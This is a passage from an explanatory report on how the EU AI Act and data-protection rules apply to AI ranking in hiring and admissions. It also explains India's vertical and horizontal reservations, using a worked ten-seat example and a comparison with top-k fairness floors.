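People enforce the directives mainly by bringing claims when they think they have suffered discrimination. The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems before and during their use. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to education. Companies that develop such a system must assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers and schools that use one must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is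 in use.

The Act sets no selection-rate threshold and prescribes no fairness metric. A program that only averages rankings with weights chosen by a person is probably not an AI system under the Act, but a model that supplies one of the rankings usually is. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). A public university that ranks applicants with AI would therefore need such an assessment, while most private employers would not.

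These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and admissions systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on quality management. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself how much testing for bias is enough.

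The Act will cover a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its ranker before the 2027 deadline and avoid major changes afterwards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as "more cosmetic than real" and says that they mostly bought time. She objects that the Act still demands too much of companies. The delay harms rejected applicants by leaving them without the required bias checks for 16 more months, though they can still sue for indirect discrimination in the meantime.

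### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To check whether its ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, an employer must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the restricted list. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use restricted data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to the employers and schools that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

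The permission is narrow, because the data must be strictly necessary and the employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The employer must also protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits harder. Early deletion could also leave an applicant without the evidence to prove a disparity, whereas under the American Uniform Guidelines employers are to keep such records. Article 4a already applies, but it does not oblige employers to look for bias.

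It also does not change the rules on positive action. An employer may use ethnicity data to find out that a test disadvantages one group and then replace the test. An employer that uses the same data to move individual applicants up the list must still satisfy the equality directives.

### How India reserves places

Indian law requires the kind of automatic preference that the European Court rejected. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Tayfun Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez, 2021) sets out the rules. The Indian Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of quota in *Indra Sawhney* (1992).

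Vertical reservations set aside places for disadvantaged groups. In India's national government jobs and universities, the shares are generally 15 per cent for Scheduled Castes, whom other castes once treated as untouchable, 7.5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 per cent for Other Backward Classes (OBC). The remaining places are open to everyone, including members of these groups. Someone from a Scheduled Caste who scores high enough for an open place takes it without using up a reserved one. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) is named after this rule, because the reserved places are added to those the group wins in open competition.

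Horizontal reservations guarantee a minimum number of places to groups with members in every caste, such as women or people with disabilities. A woman selected on her score alone counts towards the minimum. India's Supreme Court decided in 1995 that these minimums apply separately within each vertical category, including the open places (*Designing Direct Matching Mechanism for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action*, 2020).

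In *Indra Sawhney*, the Court also held that reservations should not normally exceed 50 per cent of places. Since 2019, the constitution has allowed a further 10 per cent for economically weaker sections, meaning poorer people outside the three groups above. This brought the national total to 59.5 per cent. The Court upheld the change in 2022 by three votes to two. The majority treated the 50 per cent ceiling as flexible and as applying only to the older reservations.

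### A ten-seat example

Suppose a university has ten seats, of which five are open, three are for OBC candidates and two are for Scheduled Castes (SC). At least two of the open seats, one OBC seat and one SC seat must go to women. The university starts with a single list in order of merit and fills the seats in this order:

1. It gives two open seats to the two highest-scoring women of any caste, then the other three to the highest scorers who remain.
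2. It gives one OBC seat to the highest-scoring OBC woman still without a seat, then the other two to the highest-scoring OBC candidates who remain.
3. It fills the two SC seats in the same way.

The table shows who gets a seat under the caste quotas alone, under the full procedure, and under floors of three OBC and two SC candidates in the top ten.

| Place by merit | Candidate | Caste quotas alone | Caste quotas and minimums for women | Caste floors in the top ten |
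|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General man | Open | Open | Selected |
| 2 | OBC man | Open | Open | Selected |
| 3 | General man | Open | Open | Selected |
| 4 | General man | Open | – | Selected |
| 5 | SC woman | Open | Open | Selected |
| 6 | General man | – | – | Selected |
| 7 | OBC man | OBC | OBC | Selected |
| 8 | General woman | – | Open | Selected |
| 9 | OBC man | OBC | OBC | Selected |
| 10 | General man | – | – | – |
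| 11 | OBC man | OBC | – | – |
| 12 | SC man | SC | SC | Selected |
| 13 | SC man | SC | – | – |
| 14 | OBC woman | – | OBC | – |
| 15 | SC woman | – | SC | – |

The minimums for women raise the number of women selected from one to four. In each category, women replace the lowest-scoring man or men from the same pool who would otherwise have had a seat. The 50 per cent ceiling limits only the number of reserved seats, so people from the reserved groups can take more than half of all seats, and here they take seven of the ten.

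Sönmez and Yenmez call this procedure the two-step minimum guarantee rule. They show that it has been the only lawful procedure since *Saurav Yadav* (2020), provided that nobody belongs to more than one group with a horizontal reservation. Before that decision, some authorities gave the open seats for women only to women from outside the reserved castes. An OBC woman could then lose a seat to a general-category woman with a lower score, and might have done better by hiding her caste. The Supreme Court held that open seats for women must be open to all women.

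### How the quotas differ from top-k floors

A horizontal reservation works like a floor in the top-k, applied within each category. A vertical reservation is stronger because candidates who would have been selected on merit don't count towards it. In the example, caste floors of three and two, which do count those candidates, select exactly five OBC and SC candidates, while the vertical quotas select seven. The candidates in 11th and 13th place gain seats, and the general candidates in sixth and eighth lose them.

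The difference comes from the order in which the university fills the seats. If it filled the reserved seats first, they would go to the top three OBC candidates and the top two SC candidates, and the open seats would go to the five general candidates with the highest scores, which is the same result as under the floors. By filling the open seats first, the university saves the reserved seats for people who would not otherwise get in. Chakraborty and colleagues introduce their floors with the example of a 10 per cent reservation, but that reservation is vertical, so a floor of the same size would generally help fewer people.

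Indian law also protects the order of merit within a group, which courts call *inter se* merit. This rules out algorithms for fair rank aggregation that can change the order within a group, as when Lee lost a post to Kabir under p-fairness. An Indian university that used such an algorithm on its caste categories could pass over an OBC candidate for a lower-scoring OBC candidate of the same sex. To avoid this, the university has to merge the evaluators' rankings first and then apply the quotas to the merged list.

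Indian law is still unclear about how to count people who qualify for more than one horizontal reservation. Suppose one seat must go to a woman and one to a person with a disability, and the top scorer is a woman with a disability. If she counts towards both minimums, the second seat can go to the next highest scorer. If she counts towards only one, the second seat must go to another woman or another person with a disability. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) adopts the first method, while Sönmez and Yenmez use the second. The second method can help more people from the protected groups but may select candidates with lower scores.
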